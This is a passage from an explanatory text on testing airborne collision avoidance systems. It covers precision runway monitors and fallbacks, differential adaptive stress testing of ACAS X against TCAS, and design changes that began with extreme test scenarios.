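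### Monitors and fallbacks

The US rules allowed independent approaches to runways as little as 3,000 ft apart if the airport met certain conditions. One was having a Precision Runway Monitor, a fast-updating radar watched by a specially trained controller. Neither aircraft may enter a 2,000 ft wide strip between the two approach paths. If one does, the controller steps in to prevent a collision, unless TCAS has already issued an advisory.

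A monitor of this kind only has to detect that conditions are no longer safe, early enough for the fallback to work, without having to find the flaw in a policy or predict its next action. With runways 3,000 ft apart, the strip begins 500 ft from each approach path. An aircraft flying at 140 kt and turning at 3° per second would reach it after about nine seconds, which is also when Smith puts the latest useful alert from the avoidance system. The controller can order a turn as well as a climb, but first has to notice the problem and speak to the pilot.

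The fallback can also conflict with the policy, as the controller's instruction did over Überlingen. US rules give the advisory priority, so a controller who knows that a pilot has received one may not give an instruction that contradicts it. The radar monitor also needs an extra controller, who may be hard to schedule when the weather changes unexpectedly, and only some airports had such a monitor.

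A simpler safeguard is a fixed rule in the software that overrides the optimised table. Stroeve cites ACAS Xa, which suppresses advisories to descend at low altitude. Such rules are easy to check, but they can cause new failures. In Smith's simulations, the system issued no alerts below about 1,000 ft. The two near mid-air collisions that remained in the tuning set with ACAS Xo were both slow convergences below that height. Smith considered them acceptable because the aircraft had been far enough apart before then that an earlier alert would arguably have been unwanted.

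### Keeping scenarios to compare versions

A team that accepts a failure can still replay the scenario on each new version to see whether the result has changed. A single saved encounter is a narrow test, because a small change in timing may hide the fault. Holland and colleagues therefore describe the unwanted behaviour in general terms, then search all the recordings for it by computer. For example, they counted a reversal as acceptable only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred after the first alert, because otherwise the first advisory should have been better.

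A collection of old failures cannot reveal a new weakness, however, so a team replacing one system with another also needs to find situations that the old system handled and the new one does not. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues do this in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. They run two simulators with the same random seeds, one with an ACAS X prototype and the other with TCAS, and search for likely disturbances that cause a near mid-air collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS.

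The reward extends the one used in ordinary adaptive stress testing:

- For ACAS X, the search gains a bonus, R_E, if the run fails, and loses the miss distance d₁ if it does not.
- For TCAS, it loses R_E if the run fails, and gains the miss distance d₂ if it does not.
- While both runs are still in progress, it receives log p₁ + log p₂ at each step, which favours likely paths.

If both systems fail, the bonus and the penalty cancel out. The bonus has to be large because an encounter can also score well just by having a large separation with TCAS. Suppose that in one encounter ACAS X fails and TCAS keeps the aircraft 600 ft apart, which scores R_E + 600 before the probability terms. In a second encounter, neither system fails, and the miss distances are 700 ft with ACAS X and 2,500 ft with TCAS, which scores 1,800. The first encounter scores higher only if R_E is greater than 1,200.

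Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting states drawn from the US encounter model. Each search took three hours on one processor, or about 8,100 processor-hours in total. They kept the ten best paths from each search, 27,000 in all. Only 28 contained a near mid-air collision, and these came from ten starting states, so many were probably variations of the same failure.

In one example, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 4,200 ft/min. ACAS X advised both to level off, but they could not do so before crossing in altitude. It then strengthened its advisories in the original direction, which brought the aircraft back together. With TCAS, which issued no advisory, they passed safely. In a second example, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 4,800 ft/min, and ACAS X alerted too late. TCAS alerted earlier and prevented the near mid-air collision.

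The second case shows a drawback of alerting late, although late alerting also helps ACAS X avoid many unnecessary alerts. Lee and colleagues judged the failures to be rare in operation and said designers would have to weigh them against the effect of earlier alerts on more common encounters. They did not report a change to the logic.

The search looked only for cases where ACAS X fails and TCAS succeeds, so its results cannot show which system is safer. Swapping the roles of the two systems would find the opposite cases, and the risk ratios suggest there would be more of those. Also, once the systems give different advice, the same seed can produce different pilot behaviour in the two simulators, so a difference in outcome might come partly from luck. Replaying the pilots' intended manoeuvres from the ACAS X run in the TCAS simulator would be a useful check.

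The same method can compare two versions of a system to look for new faults after an update. Repeatedly tuning the system against the same comparisons would make them a weaker test, and Stroeve argues that authorities should use sufficiently independent methods when they approve a design.

### Design changes that began with extreme tests

The ACAS X developers found the repeated reversals and disruptive alerts by replaying recorded encounters, and the problem with parallel approaches by testing normal operations and specific procedures. None of these faults, which they fixed during tuning, came from the extreme encounter set. In 2012, Kochenderfer and colleagues wrote that more comprehensive stress testing might still change the logic, and a year later Holland and colleagues listed it as future work. The tuning record is good evidence that using failures outside the planning model can improve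 a design, but it does not show that using physically impossible scenarios can.

TCAS is a closer example. Deliberately difficult tests in the Seattle simulations prompted a correction to its logic in version 6.04a, although the original encounter was plausible. The runway spacing rules are another example, though there extreme tests changed operations instead of software.

The impossible 45° change of course in Smith's tests comes closest to the textbook's claim. Comparing it with a gradual turn helped show that late detection was the problem, which is the kind of thing an unrealistic scenario is meant to reveal. But the thesis ends with a recommendation and doesn't report a design change based on that diagnosis.

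The more recent repair to Autoware, after its car got stuck at a roundabout in the 2026 tests, began with ordinary traffic.

In a convincing case, the designers would start with a scenario that they had ruled out as unrealistic and never added to the optimisation. They would identify the cause of the failure, change the design because of it, and show that the new version did better in realistic encounters with the same cause. They would also need to check that ordinary testing had not already exposed the fault. Developers may have made such changes without publishing them, since they can describe a repair in a release note without mentioning the test that prompted it.
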